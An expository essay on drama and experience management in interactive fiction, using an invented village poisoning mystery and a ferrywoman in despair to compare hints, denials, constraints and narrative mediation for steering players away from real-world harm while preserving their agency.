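# Steering Users Away from Harm in Interactive Stories While Preserving Their Agency

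## Interactive stories, drama managers and the problem of a harmful turn

An interactive story is a story whose course depends partly on what its user does, usually while playing one of the characters. The user, or player, may be reading a gamebook, playing a video game or typing dialogue to a chatbot. Because players help decide what happens next, they can also turn the story in a harmful direction. The system can respond with a refusal, openly saying that it will not do what the player asked, which at least pauses the story. It can also use redirection, which continues the story in another direction, for example by having a character change the subject, a messenger arrive or a door turn out to be locked. Computer scientists have worked on redirection since the late 1980s, under the names drama management and, later, experience management. Most of them wanted to make stories better, and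 very little of their work concerned safety.

The simplest interactive story is the choose-your-own-adventure book. *Interactive Narrative* (Riedl and Bulitko, 2013) describes such a book as a graph in which each node is a passage of text and each arrow is a choice the reader can make. The author writes every path by hand, so nothing can happen that the author did not include. This can require a lot of writing. A book with two options at each of ten successive choices, and no branches that rejoin, would need 1,024 endings.

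Software can let the player act freely instead of picking from a list, but this creates a different problem, because the player may do something the author didn't plan for. Riedl and Bulitko imagine a player who, as Hamlet, kills Claudius in the first act instead of hesitating. Shakespeare didn't write what the other characters would do next.

The newest form is a chat with an AI narrator, a large language model that describes the world, voices its characters and works out what follows from whatever the player types. A gamebook is fully written before the reader opens it, so an editor can remove anything dangerous. But an AI narrator produces its sentences during play, so a dangerous passage can appear that no author wrote or read.

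### Freedom against authorial intent

Mateas (1999) wrote in *An Oz-Centric Review of Interactive Drama and Believable Agents* that "story is predestination; interaction is freedom." In an Aristotelian drama, tension rises slowly, climbs faster after an inciting incident, peaks, and then falls. A player who can do anything at any time has no particular reason to follow that pattern. According to Riedl and Bulitko, players usually break a story because they do not know what the author had planned. Some are trying to take it in a direction they prefer, and a few are mischievously testing the system's limits. Players probably make harmful turns for the same mix of reasons, which is a reason not to treat them all as opponents.

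Early designers handled the conflict with local triggers, rules such as "if the player enters the cellar, the guard shouts". Roberts and Isbell, in *A Survey and Qualitative Analysis of Recent Advances in Drama Management*, report that these triggers do not scale and that a central drama manager took over their job. This program tracks the whole story and guides it by acting on the world and its characters. Roberts and Isbell define interactive drama as lying between traditional drama, in which the manager would block every player action, and complete player autonomy, in which there would be no manager. In interactive drama, the manager acts seldom and influences events without dictating them.

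### From Laurel's playwright to the experience manager

The idea goes back to Brenda Laurel, who worked under Alan Kay at Atari's research lab in the early 1980s. She planned a room of wraparound screens in which a hidden human playwright would direct projected images and live actors around a visitor. Atari disbanded the group by early 1984, after the video game market crashed, according to 50 Years of Text Games' *1994*, an article on the research that followed. In her 1986 dissertation, Laurel replaced the playwright with software. Wardrip-Fruin (2008), in *EP 8.4*, describes the design as an expert system that controlled both the characters and the world around the player. The dissertation was a feasibility study, and the system remained hypothetical.

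Joseph Bates's Oz Project at Carnegie Mellon University set out to build something like it, and first tried the idea without a computer. In 1990 the group dressed a small studio theatre as a bus station, with three trained actors wearing headphones and an off-stage director who had a graph of possible events. A volunteer was told only to buy a ticket to a relative's funeral. The clerk stalled, a nearly blind passenger asked for help, and a young man's begging escalated into robbery at knifepoint, until the clerk offered the volunteer a gun. Wardrip-Fruin recounts that volunteers found it gripping, while people watching from outside thought it dragged. Bates and his colleagues took this as support for their design, which combined independent characters, a participant inside the drama, and a manager adjusting the pace. However, the experiment supports the design only as a way to engage participants,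 and it relied on a human director working with human actors.

Bates compared the director and the user to the two sides in a game of chess. In the passage that *50 Years of Text Games* reproduces, the director wins if the finished history fits the creator's aesthetic goals. Bates (1993), in *Artificial Intelligence and Interactive Art*, described the same goal more mildly, as a theory of drama that would "gently shape" the user's experience. In later surveys, Roberts and Isbell credit the drama manager to Laurel, while Riedl and Bulitko credit it to a paper that Bates published in 1992. Both attributions are reasonable, since Laurel proposed the idea and Bates's group tried to make it work.

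Riedl and Bulitko prefer the term "experience manager" to the narrower "drama manager" because training exercises and lessons also need guiding and need not be dramatic. *Dynamic Experience Management in Virtual Worlds for Entertainment, Education, and Training* (Riedl, Stern and colleagues, 2008) had already named all three uses in its title. Riedl and Bulitko add that the user should not be aware of the manager or its interventions. This concealment is ordinary practice for a plot twist, but it is much more contentious when a system is steering someone away from harm.

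### The four parts of a drama manager

In a hypothetical village murder mystery, the player investigates the death of the miller, who was poisoned. The system controls the apothecary, who sold something to half the suspects. The player asks her about the poison, as any detective would, but then starts asking for real ingredients, amounts and steps, and wants them to work outside the game.

Every drama manager, on the analysis of Roberts and Isbell, has four components.

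**Plot points** are the significant events that the manager reasons about. In the village, they might include finding the body, learning that the miller died of poison, hearing whom the apothecary served, and naming the killer. Some must come before others. For example, the player cannot enter a locked room before finding the key. A story is any sequence of plot points that follows these constraints, and it need not include every plot point.

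A drama manager steers the story through **manager actions**. In search-based drama management, which Bates originated and Peter Weyhrauch developed, the manager can cause a plot point, deny it permanently or temporarily, re-enable it, hint at it, or do nothing. Roberts and Isbell give the example of an author who wants the player to enter a certain building. Herding the player through the door would be too obvious, so the manager might arrange for noises to come from inside.

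**A player model** estimates how the player will respond. Weyhrauch's is very plain. Each plot point has a weight, and the chance that a given one comes next is its weight divided by the total weight of all the plot points currently possible:

P(i) = wᵢ / Σⱼ wⱼ

A hint multiplies the weight of one plot point by a fixed amount. If three plot points are open and each has a weight of 1, each has a one in three chance. A hint that triples one plot point's weight raises its chance to three in five. The other two stay possible, so hints leave the player more freedom than denials do.

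**A model of the author's intent** determines which stories the manager favors. In the Oz manager, this model is an evaluation function, a formula that scores a complete sequence of plot points. Mateas estimated that a typical film has 12 to 15 plot points. Twelve can be arranged in 479,001,600 orders, and he expected the vast majority to make no sense. The author therefore starts from a story that works, figures out why it works, and expresses the reasons as features that the function can score.

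This last component shows most clearly what the field was trying to achieve. Roberts and Isbell point out that the score measures how good the author thinks the story is, not what the player likes. Their list of ten desirable qualities in a drama manager includes speed, replayability, player autonomy and invisibility, but nothing about harm to the player or anyone else. *Experience Management in Multi-player Games* (2019) likewise presents drama management as a way to maintain narrative quality by balancing player agency against authorial intent.

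In principle, a drama manager could also steer a story away from harm. Riedl and Bulitko describe a story as a path through possible states of the world, some of which make for a poor experience, and the manager keeps the path out of those states. A designer could add "the apothecary has recited a working recipe" to the states to avoid. But that is an inference from the formalism, and it ignores the stricter standard that preventing harm requires. A manager succeeds if it makes dull stories rarer, but making working recipes rarer isn't enough, because some users would still receive them.

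Training systems depart furthest from the goal of plot quality, and they can steer toward a bad outcome because a scene that ends badly may be the lesson. *Intelligent De-Escalation Training via Emotion-Inspired Narrative Planning*, by Fisher, Siler and Ware, presents a manager, still in development, for virtual-reality police training. It leads to a bad ending exactly when the player's mistakes make one possible.

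### What redirection can take away

Redirection is attractive because it promises to preserve the player's agency, so judging it requires a definition of agency. The most familiar is Janet Murray's in *Hamlet on the Holodeck* (1997), "the satisfying power to take meaningful action" and see the results of one's choices. Wardrip-Fruin, Mateas and colleagues explain in *Agency Reconsidered* (2009) that Murray distinguished agency from mere activity. Players in a board game of pure chance spin dials and move pieces, but they lack agency because they choose none of the effects. Chess gives players a great deal of agency within very strict rules.

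Mateas (2004), in *A Preliminary Poetics*, first published in 2001, shifted attention from the player's feeling of agency to the structure of the work. He argued that players experience agency when the things they can do match the things the plot gives them reason to do. *Zork Grand Inquisitor* gives players many objects to manipulate but little sense of why any of them matters, so they wander. The shooter *Quake* gives players a clear reason to kill monsters and good means of doing it, so they don't miss being able to talk to the monsters. Adding actions to a game that has this balance may well reduce agency, which suggests that closing off an option isn't always a loss.

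Wardrip-Fruin and colleagues argue that agency arises when the game allows what players want to do and players want to do what the game allows, supported by a working model of the fictional world. They use Eliza, an early chatbot that played a psychotherapist, as a cautionary example. Its open text box invited users to say anything, but the illusion broke down once they did. EIS Blog's *agency reconsidered* (2009) therefore gives this design rule: "Agency requires evoking the desires a work satisfies."

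These accounts lead to different judgments of the apothecary scene, though none of them addresses dangerous requests. Suppose she changes the subject when the player asks for the recipe. By Murray's definition, the player loses agency because the action had no result, unless the evasion itself counts as one (she looks frightened, and now the player has a clue). Mateas's balance is preserved, because a murder mystery gives the detective reason to ask who bought the poison and when, but no reason to ask for quantities that work in a real kitchen. For Wardrip-Fruin and colleagues, agency drops because the player wants something the system will not supply. The remedy is to design a world that has already made the player more curious about the suspects than about the chemistry.

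The fiction can also explain why players' actions are limited. Laurel observed that nobody resents gravity in a game world. *A Critical Review of Interactive Drama Systems*, by Arinbjarnar, Barber and Kudenko, takes up this observation and argues that players will still believe they are free if the constraints fit their idea of the world. In one system it reviews, the player begins by finding their own dead body and spends the story as a ghost, which explains why they can do so little.

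In *Commitment to Meaning*, Tanenbaum and Tanenbaum (2009) reject the premise that the player is an agent of chaos whom the designer must keep correcting. They redefine agency as commitment to meaning, by which they mean that the player expresses an intent within the story and gets a fitting response. Their best example is a corridor in *Metal Gear Solid 4*, where the hero crawls through deadly microwaves while the player hammers a single button. The hero cannot die as long as the player presses it every few seconds, yet players wrote that they had cried.

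That definition describes well why people enjoy such scenes, and it suggests how redirection might go well: the apothecary answers the detective's wish to catch a killer and ignores the request for a recipe. But it is far too lenient as a test of whether a system has respected its players, because a designer could remove every choice and still claim to have preserved agency. "Agency" should mean the actual power to change the story by meaningful action, and "perceived agency" should mean how much of that power the player feels they have. The corridor offers plenty of perceived agency and almost no actual agency. Scholars still have not settled the matter. *Infrastructure of Agency* (2024) starts from Murray's definition and calls the concept tricky.

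### Where the harm lands

A turn can look harmful without harming anyone. Murder, cruelty and grief are common in fiction, and the Oz Project's founding experiment put a knife and a gun in front of its volunteers. A drama manager should usually let dark fiction proceed. It may still steer for pace or taste, as any author would, but treating poisoning as a hazard in a story about a poisoning takes the story away from the player without making anyone safer.

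The recipe is different because it would still work outside the game, even though a fictional apothecary recited it. The player's reason for asking matters little, since a curious novelist and a real poisoner would receive the same text. The limit should therefore apply to the specific content, not the theme. The apothecary can sell poison, lie about it and confess, and the killer can use it, as long as the story never gives a workable method. The limit also has to hold however often the player asks, so hints that only make the recipe less likely to appear are not enough. The mystery doesn't need the recipe, so withholding it has little effect on the plot.

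Harm to the player is harder to see. In a second invented case, the player voices a ferrywoman in a fantasy kingdom, who remarks one evening that nobody would notice if she were gone. A few turns later she says she is tired of the night shift and the neighbours upstairs, neither of which is in the story. This may be good characterisation, a writer borrowing from life, or the player expressing their own despair in the only way they are willing to.

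The concern here is the player's state of mind outside the story, not a dangerous passage that the system could withhold. A player model like Weyhrauch's doesn't measure that state, since it estimates only which plot point will come next. Ordinary plot repair could even make things worse. If the drama manager sends a cheerful stranger to the ferry, the ferrywoman may cheer up while the player learns that the subject is unwelcome. Breaking off the story at every sad line would also be a mistake, since it would punish people for writing sad characters and might close off the one place where this player was prepared to talk. The system first has to find out whether the despair is the player's or only the character's. If it is the player's, the system has to help the player and not just the ferrywoman, which may mean stepping outside the story.

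## Choosing when and how strongly to intervene

After every significant event, a drama manager has to decide whether to leave the player alone, nudge the story or close off part of it. In one long-established family of methods, the author writes a formula that scores stories, and the drama manager looks for the action that leads to the best score on average. This works reasonably well for plot but much less well for preventing something that must never happen, because an action with an excellent average score can still allow the worst case.

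### Looking ahead like a chess program

Search-based drama management uses a procedure borrowed from chess programs. Weyhrauch's manager, Moe, guided *Tea for Three*, a murder mystery adapted from the text game *Deadline*, in which the player is a police detective. Thue (2015) reconstructs the system in detail and describes play as alternating moves by the player and the manager.

The author first divides the story into plot points and specifies which must come before others. In *Tea for Three*, the player cannot catch George before confronting him. *Search-Based Drama Management in the Interactive Fiction Anchorhead* (Nelson and Mateas, 2005) applies the method to a larger horror game and allows alternative prerequisites. The player can ask a vagrant about a child named William only after learning that William exists, which any of three discoveries can reveal. These constraints record what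 is possible in the game world but not what the author prefers.

The list of plot points also limits what the manager can react to. In *Beyond Story Graphs*, Mateas writes that one plot point may cover five or ten minutes of wandering, talking and picking things up. The manager plans its next move only when the game reports that a plot point has occurred. Nelson and Mateas therefore advise authors to represent every event they might want to change, though each addition slows the search. If the village mystery has a single plot point called "talk to the apothecary", its manager cannot distinguish a conversation about her customers from one about doses.

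Next come the manager's five actions, for which Nelson, Roberts and colleagues (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning for Declarative Optimization-Based Drama Management*, give concrete examples:

- Cause: a character hands the player an item.
- Deny: the item vanishes from the world before the player has noticed it.
- Temporarily deny: a character refuses to speak to the player for now.
- Re-enable: the character becomes talkative again.
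- Hint: a character lets slip where the item is.

An action also has to make sense in the scene. The vagrant can't plausibly bring up a subject while the player is across town, so Nelson and Mateas restricted some actions to particular places. They also preferred temporary denials to permanent ones, because a permanent denial might be the best move in 90% of cases but leave the manager stuck in the other 10%, when the story turns out to need the missing event. This reasoning is sound for plot events but doesn't apply to the recipe, since no version of the mystery needs one.

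The manager predicts the player's behavior with Weyhrauch's model, giving all open plot points equal weight until a hint raises one. The author's score for a finished story is a weighted sum of features, each ranging from 0 to 1 in the *Anchorhead* version. Some features reward qualities of the story, such as consecutive events in the same place or discoveries motivated by earlier events. Two others rate the manager's interventions. "Choices" measures how many plot points could have come next at each step, so it falls when the manager forces or blocks events. "Manipulativity" penalizes conspicuous meddling, using a number the author gives each action for how likely the player is to notice something suspicious.

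The name is misleading, because the feature measures how visible an action is, not whether the influence is fair. A book that silently disappears can score better than a guard who bars the library door, although the guard lets the player know that there is a limit. This preference is sensible for a ghost story, but in a system that steers people away from harm it would favor covert methods.

With these pieces in place, the program searches. It imagines each action it could take, each plot point that might follow, each action it could take after that, and so on to the end of the story. The value of a history h is

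V(h) = maxₐ Σᵢ P(i | h, a) · V(h, a, i)

where a is a manager action (or doing nothing), i is the next plot point, and a completed story is worth whatever the author's formula gives it. The manager takes the maximum over its own moves and the average over the player's. A chess program would assume the worst reply instead. Nelson and Mateas (2008), in *Another Look at Search-Based Drama Management*, justify averaging on the ground that a player is not trying to minimize the author's score. That is true of most players most of the time, but someone who is set on getting the recipe is, on that one point, an opponent.

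Searching to the end of a story is rarely practical. Weyhrauch could do it for *Tea for Three* with a table of about 2.7 million entries, but a single day of *Anchorhead* would have needed hundreds of millions. His shortcut, SAS+, looks a few moves ahead and then averages the scores of randomly sampled continuations. In simulated play of *Tea for Three*, the average story managed by SAS+ reached the 97th percentile of unmanaged stories. Nelson and Mateas reached only the 64th percentile with it in *Anchorhead*. When they gave the manager far more ways to cause, block and re-enable events, it did worse than no manager. SAS+ scores moves as if the manager will take no further action, so it handles badly any move that depends on a later one, such as a temporary denial that has to be lifted.

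### A hint against a denial

Suppose the detective in the village has three possible next steps: search the ledger (A), question the healer (B) or corner the apothecary for a recipe (C). Each has a weight of 1 and, to keep the arithmetic short, a single value for the whole story that would follow: 0.6 for A, 0.8 for B and −1 for C. The manager can do nothing, hint at the healer, or deny C. The hint triples B's weight and carries a penalty of 0.05, since the player might notice it. The denial carries a penalty of 0.4, since it is more conspicuous and takes away a choice.

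- Doing nothing: (0.6 + 0.8 − 1) / 3 = 0.13
- Hinting at B: (0.6 + 3 × 0.8 − 1) / 5 − 0.05 = 0.35
- Denying C: (0.6 + 0.8) / 2 − 0.4 = 0.30

The hint wins narrowly. If C is worth −3 instead, the order changes.

| Action | Chance of C | Value if C = −1 | Value if C = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 33% | 0.13 | −0.53 |
| Hint at B | 20% | 0.35 | −0.05 |
| Deny C | 0% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If C is worth c, hinting is worth 0.55 + 0.2c and denying is worth 0.30. The two are equal at c = −1.25, and denying is the better choice below that.

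If C is only a dull detour, the first result is fine, because the manager has kept the player's options open and made the better scene more likely. But if C is a working recipe, the manager has accepted a one in five chance of releasing it in exchange for 0.05 points of story quality. The risk also accumulates. If new leads keep replacing the ones the player has followed, the same choice recurs, and over five rounds of hinting the recipe has a 67% chance of appearing (1 − 0.8⁵). A stronger hint reduces the chance but doesn't remove it. To get C down to 1% in a single round, the hint would have to multiply B's weight by 98.

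### Training against a difficult player

Nelson, Roberts and colleagues tried to overcome the limits of search by doing the difficult computation before play begins. They recast the problem as a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe decisions under uncertainty using states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and a reward. Here the state is everything that has happened so far, in order. The actions are the manager's, the probabilities come from the player model, and the reward is the author's score for the finished story. A solution is a policy, which assigns an action to every state.

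They used temporal-difference learning to find one. The program plays thousands of simulated games and, after each step, moves its estimate of the previous state's value toward its estimate of the next state's value. Only completed stories have known scores, but over many games these updates carry the scores back to the estimates for early states. During real play, the manager picks the action that leads to the highest estimate, so the player doesn't have to wait for a long search.

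Their main innovation concerned the simulated player. It would seem natural to train the manager on the kind of player it will meet, but they used one that consults the manager's own estimates and acts on them, either to help or to hinder. They called this self-adversarial / self-cooperative exploration, or SASCE. The simulated player moves to state sᵢ with a probability proportional to

e^(α · β(sᵢ) · V(sᵢ))

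V is the manager's current estimate of how good the state is. The player is cooperative when α is positive and adversarial when it is negative. β is normally 1 and rises above 1 for states that the manager has hinted at.

In the village example, the simulated detective corners the apothecary 8% of the time with α = 1 and 73% of the time with α = −1. If the manager then hints at the healer and the hint sets β to 3, the adversarial detective's chance of going for the recipe rises to 81%, because the hint shows the detective a good scene to avoid. A manager trained only with curious, suggestible players would never encounter this reaction.

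On one subplot of *Anchorhead*, the average story managed by search reached the 43rd percentile of unmanaged stories, compared with the 80th for ordinary learning and the 83rd for SASCE. The median improved more, from about the 71st percentile with ordinary learning to the 84th with SASCE. The best results generally came from mixing adversarial and cooperative training, and purely adversarial training did poorly on a larger portion of the game, so Roberts and Isbell slightly overstate when they describe SASCE as preparing for the worst possible player.

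Nelson and colleagues suggest that the manager learns from an occasional adversary to keep players out of situations where they could easily "do harm to the story". Policies trained in different ways began to differ at around the fifth plot point, and the team inferred that the important decisions had been made by the fifth or sixth. Early decisions may matter for real harm too. It is probably easier to establish early on that the apothecary's formula book burned years ago than to silence her once the player is demanding quantities.

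But this remains an inference. SASCE made bad stories rarer for simulated players exploring more or less at random, which does not establish that a determined person would fail to reach one.

### Aiming at a range of stories

A manager can also optimize so effectively that it leaves players little choice. When Nelson and colleagues gave their manager actions for every plot point, it found a handful of excellent stories and forced nearly every simulated player into them. *Targeting Specific Distributions of Trajectories in MDPs* (Roberts, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) responded by changing the manager's goal. In targeted trajectory distribution Markov decision processes (TTD-MDPs), the story's author specifies how often each possible story should occur, and the manager tries to match those frequencies over many playthroughs.

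It does so by mixing its actions. If t is the story so far and t′ is that story with one more event, the manager looks for probabilities P(a | t) that satisfy

P(t′ | t) = Σₐ P(t′ | a, t) · P(a | t)

The left side is the target, and P(t′ | a, t) comes from the player model. Suppose the author of the village mystery wants the player to corner the apothecary in 10% of playthroughs. The chance of this is 20% if the manager hints and zero if it denies, so the manager can meet the target by doing each half the time.

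An author can also set a target of zero, which is the closest this line of work comes to a ban. In *Anchorhead*, Roberts and colleagues set a target of zero for every story that scored below 0.55. The full tree of possible stories was too large to build, so they sampled part of it and gave the manager a fallback for when play left the sample. Almost no story fell below the cutoff when the fallback was search, but when it was to do nothing, bad stories became more common, nearly the opposite of what the team intended. A ban based on sampled stories therefore depends heavily on what the manager does when play leaves the sample.

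Some targets also cannot be reached. The same paper proves that no mixture of actions can hit a target exactly if every action overshoots it. *A Globally Optimal Algorithm for TTD-MDPs* (Bhat, Roberts and colleagues, 2007) gives the starkest case, where an outcome's target is zero but every available action leaves it some chance of happening. In the village, a manager that can hint at the healer but cannot deny C will never get the recipe's probability below 20%.

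When the target is unreachable, Bhat and colleagues' algorithm finds the best approximation by minimizing the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ p · log(p / q), where p is a story's target frequency and q is the frequency the manager achieves. This is a reasonable measure of closeness, but it doesn't penalize forbidden stories directly. A forbidden story has p = 0, so its term is zero, and it affects the total only by taking probability from permitted stories.

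Suppose the target is 50% ledger, 50% healer and 0% recipe, and the manager can only hint at the healer or do nothing. Hinting every time would bring the recipe down to 20%. The algorithm would instead hint 62.5% of the time and leave the recipe at 25%, because that gives a better balance between the ledger (25%) and the healer (50%). This is optimal for the problem as posed, but plainly wrong if the recipe is dangerous. The algorithm treats the zero as a number to approximate, so it can accept more of the recipe to bring the other outcomes closer to their targets.

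### Penalties and constraints

All these methods treat C as something bad to weigh against other things. A firm limit needs a different kind of rule. Thue's general framework for experience management separates two functions that serve this purpose. A decision constraint takes the history so far and returns the options that the manager may consider. An objective function then ranks whatever is left:

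choice = the option a in K(h) with the highest score

where K(h) is the permitted set after history h. Mori, Thue and Schiffel (2019), in *A Structured Analysis of Experience Management Techniques*, find such constraints in quite different systems. The zombie game *Left 4 Dead*, for instance, lets its manager choose only between sending more and more zombies and not doing so. Designers can list the permitted options by hand for each situation, or they can write preconditions for the program to check. Preconditions look better suited to a recipe, since nobody can list every conversation in which one might come up.

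In the village, the constraint would exclude every option that leaves the player able to get the recipe. That rules out doing nothing and hinting, so the manager chooses denial, which scores 0.30 whether C is worth −1, −3 or, for a player who would be thrilled to get the recipe, +5. The manager can then use the scoring formula to pick the safe continuation that makes the best scene. The apothecary might lie, faint, flee the village or offer the name of a customer instead.

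Even a very large penalty for harm does not guarantee that the manager will prevent it, although Thue shows that a suitably written objective function can reproduce any rule for choosing. With C scored at −1,000, the manager in the table would certainly deny it. But if the player model instead estimated the chance of C at one in 10,000, the expected loss would be about 0.1. That is less than the 0.4 lost by denying it, so the manager would leave the recipe available. In a scoring formula like the one for *Anchorhead*, features cannot exceed 1, so a harm feature with 30% of the total weight could lower a story's score by at most 0.30, which a sufficiently good plot could offset.

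An infinite penalty avoids both problems and behaves like a constraint, as long as some option brings the chance of C to zero. If none does, every option scores minus infinity and the calculation can't rank them. Thue's definition requires the permitted set to contain at least one option. For safety, then, the designer has to supply an acceptable response for every situation, which may have to be an open refusal if no event inside the story would work.

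Constraints are blunt, so they suit only limits that an author can state narrowly. Weights are better for pace, gore and taste. The ferrywoman's case requires finding out what is wrong, which neither weights nor constraints can do.

### Who sets the values

The author, not the calculation, decides whether C is worth −1 or −3, and a modest change across the −1.25 line replaces a gentle hint with a closed door. The result may surprise even a careful author because, as Bhat and colleagues concede, a scoring formula may produce a different spread of stories from the one its designer intended.

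The weights also determine how much freedom players have. Nelson and Mateas (2008) examined a version of *Anchorhead* in which a playthrough lasted 16 plot points and the manager had as much control as possible. The search-based manager and the TTD-MDP manager each intervened about 15 times per story. When the weight on choices was raised from 15% of the total score to 50%, both intervened about five times. Nelson and Mateas concluded that TTD-MDPs provide variety but not agency, because a player forced into a randomly chosen story still has no influence. This seems right, at least for actual rather than perceived agency.

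The same adjustment would be dangerous if only a penalty held back the recipe. The choices feature counts a denial, but not a hint, as a loss of freedom. Suppose a designer wants to give players more say over the mystery and doubles the deduction for a denial in the village from 0.4 to 0.8. Denying C is now worth −0.10, so the hint, at −0.05, scores higher again even though C is still worth −3. The change also restores a 20% chance of the recipe. A constraint separates the decision about the recipe from the decision about how much freedom players have over the plot.

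Players could reasonably set some of the values themselves. *Drama Management and Player Modeling for Interactive Fiction Games*, by Sharma, Ontañón and colleagues, describes a manager for *Anchorhead* that uses players' feedback to personalize its guidance. Such feedback is a good way to learn whether someone enjoys puzzles or dislikes gore, but a poor basis for deciding whether to provide the recipe, because the recipe could endanger people who aren't playing, and a player who kept asking for it would teach the system to provide it.

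### When the player model is wrong

The forecasts used to choose interventions are crude, and later systems were also tested with Weyhrauch's simulated player, which acts almost at random. Nelson and Mateas point out that it ignores even where things are, although people are much more likely to come across what is nearby. Nelson and colleagues mention a player who finds a key and ought to unlock the door next, but never sees the door because it is in a dark corner.

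The forecast also depends on how the author divides the story into plot points, because each plot point gets equal weight. If the author splits "question the healer" into two plot points, the estimated chance of C falls from one in three to one in four, even though the detective is just as interested in the recipe as before.

When two options are close in value, a small error in the forecast can change which is better. In the first version of the example, where C is worth −1, the hint is the better choice. But denial is better if the player's true weight for C is above about 1.19 rather than the assumed 1. If the true weight is 8, because the player came for the recipe, the hint leaves a 67% chance of C and is worth −0.47 instead of the predicted 0.35. If the player ignores hints, the chance of C stays at 33%. Denial is worth 0.30 in all these cases, because the player's desire for C has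 no effect once C is closed. Constraints are therefore most useful when the forecast is least reliable.

Better predictions of what the player will do would still improve every intervention milder than a firm limit. Thue allows the predicted action to depend on what the player has already done. In his example, a player who fought a troll has a 10% chance of stopping to help a traveller, while one who talked to the troll has an 80% chance. By the same logic, the manager should treat a detective who has asked for quantities three times as more likely to ask again, and it should stop relying on hints well before the fourth request.

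However, a forecast learned from behavior can be wrong about people. A novelist checking a detail may ask the same three questions as a poisoner. The mistake affects the novelist very little if the system only withholds the recipe, but treating them as an adversary throughout the mystery also takes away their freedom in parts of the story that were never dangerous.

Denial can also fail in a way that no player model can fix. These calculations give a denied plot point a probability of zero, which assumes that the game can enforce the denial. That is usually a fair assumption in a conventional text game, where the player can't get an item that the program has removed. But an apothecary who improvises her lines could still reveal the recipe after the manager has marked that plot point as impossible.

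## Changing the story world to absorb or block an action

A ban on an event works only if something in the story world prevents the event. One family of drama managers starts with a complete story and works out which player actions would break it. The manager then either rewrites the story around such an action or makes the action fail. The best-known version is narrative mediation, which Riedl, Saretto and Young (2003) introduced in *Managing interaction between users and agents in a multi-agent storytelling environment*.

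### Detecting an action that breaks the plan

A mediation system represents the story as a plan made up of steps, constraints on their order, and causal links. A causal link, written s₁ →ᵉ s₂, means that step s₁ makes some condition e true and a later step s₂ needs it.

Suppose the plan for the village mystery has the detective find a receipt, hear from the apothecary which customer bought the poison, and accuse him at the inn. The apothecary has to be alive to name him, so a causal link requires the condition "the apothecary is alive" to hold from the start of the story until that conversation. If the detective stabs her before then, the link breaks and the plan can't be completed.

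*Proactive Mediation in Plan-Based Narrative Environments* (Harris, 2005) describes a system that classifies each player action by its effect on the story plan. An action is constituent if the plan already calls for it, such as picking up a receipt that the plan requires the player to take. Most actions are consistent, which means they are outside the plan but don't interfere with it, such as gossiping with an innkeeper. An action is exceptional if it undoes a condition that one step of the plan has established and a later step still needs.

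Mediation protects a condition only while the rest of the plot depends on it. Once the apothecary has named the customer, no later step depends on the apothecary, so stabbing her becomes a consistent action and the system allows it.

### Accommodation and intervention

Accommodation is one of two ways the system can respond to an exceptional action. The action succeeds, and the planner finds another route to the ending. *Structure, Agency, and Improvisation in Human-Led Digital Interactive Narrative Exercises* (Fisher, Siler and Ware, 2025) describes the standard case, in which another character takes over a dead character's role. In the village story, the apothecary dies, so her apprentice, who kept the accounts, names the customer instead.

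Intervention keeps the original plan and changes what the action does. For example, the detective lunges, but the knife misses. The system needs a list of failure modes, which are alternative versions of an action with different effects, such as the jammed gun that Riedl and Bulitko mention. Harris gives the example of an Indiana Jones scene in which the player reaches for an idol that sits on a trap. The system can intervene by having a colleague grab his wrist, or accommodate the action by letting him take the idol and sending a boulder after him.

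Planning can be too slow while the player waits, so the system prepares its responses in a policy table. Each entry pairs an exceptional action with the part of the story where it would disrupt the plan and a ranked list of responses. Every accommodation produces a new plan, which needs its own table. If each plan had ten possible exceptions, covering any three in a row would take 1,110 alternative plans (10 + 100 + 1,000). The system that Harris worked on therefore fills the first table with interventions alone, starts the story, and adds accommodations as it finishes computing them. As a result, if a player takes an exceptional action early, the system is more likely to make the action fail, for example by jamming a gun, than to change the plot.

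### A recipe breaks no link

The request for a recipe wouldn't trigger any of these mechanisms. No later step depends on the apothecary keeping quiet about doses, so reciting them is a consistent action. Mediation protects the story's coherence, and a working recipe doesn't necessarily disrupt that.

A designer could make secrecy part of the plan by adding "nobody has given a working method" to the conditions that must hold at the end of the story. The condition is true at the start, so its causal link spans the whole story, and any action that reveals the method threatens that link.

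A planner that accommodates actions could still reveal the recipe to the player. It accommodates an action by dropping the broken link and looking for another way to satisfy the ending. If its possible events include a blow to the head that causes amnesia, it could let the apothecary recite the recipe and have the detective forget it before the last scene. That plan would be valid even though the player would still have the recipe. The designer therefore also has to rule out accommodation for this one condition. Harris's system can express this limit with a "preservation link", which keeps a condition in force over an interval even though no later step needs it. He used it to stop the planner from putting back an event it had just removed.

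Accommodation is the better response to nearly everything else the detective might do. If the detective burns down the shop or elopes with the chief suspect, a good planner will work that into the story.

It can go badly wrong in the ferrywoman's case, however. Suppose the player writes that she walks away from the river one night and doesn't come back. Someone has to row for the plot to continue, so the standard repair is to put a new ferryman at the oars by morning. But her player had remarked that nobody would notice if she were gone, and replacing her overnight confirms it.

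### Blocking an attempt before the player makes it

Basic intervention lets the player attempt an action and then makes it fail. Harris describes a player who besieges a castle, captures the nobleman inside and tries to kill him, but every swing of the sword misses. By then the player has spent a long time pursuing this goal, and the system has done nothing to discourage it.

His remedy, which he later published with R. Michael Young, is proactive mediation. The system uses plan recognition to infer what the player is trying to achieve from their actions so far. It then merges that inferred plan with the story's plan, looks for exceptional steps that have not happened yet, and changes the world in advance.

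In Harris's test story, the player is a spy in an office building. In the planned story, a collaborator gives her a master key, she enters her boss's office to look for secret documents, and the boss arrives by elevator and catches her. But the player has learned the boss's habits and plans to use the key to enter the power room and sabotage the elevator. Harris's program found five ways to deal with this. The village column in the table shows a similar, imagined problem. The healer is due to lend the detective a key to the apothecary's shop to check the accounts, but the detective plans to use it to read a formula book in the back room.

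| Response | In the office story | In the village |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution: an action on the way fails | The power-room door jams | The back-room door sticks |
| Aversion: a change in the world makes the action impossible | A guard watches the power room | The apothecary's brother settles down to work in the back room |
| Disablement: the system withdraws a step of its own that would have helped | The collaborator hands over a key to the office only | The healer lends a key to the accounts desk only |
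| Reordering: the help arrives later | The collaborator waits until the boss is upstairs | No safe moment exists |
| Accommodation: the action succeeds | The boss takes the stairs | The detective reads the recipe |

The last two responses work in the office example because the elevator matters only until the boss has used it and he can do without it. The recipe is equally dangerous throughout the story, so only the first three responses remain available for it.

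Substitution changes the result of an action the player tries. A detective who pushes at the door and feels it stick may well go and find a crowbar. Aversion and disablement remove the opportunity to try. If the brother is in the room, the detective can see an obstacle and perhaps think of a way to lure him out, but with the smaller key, the detective sees no obstacle, having never known that the healer was going to lend a better one.

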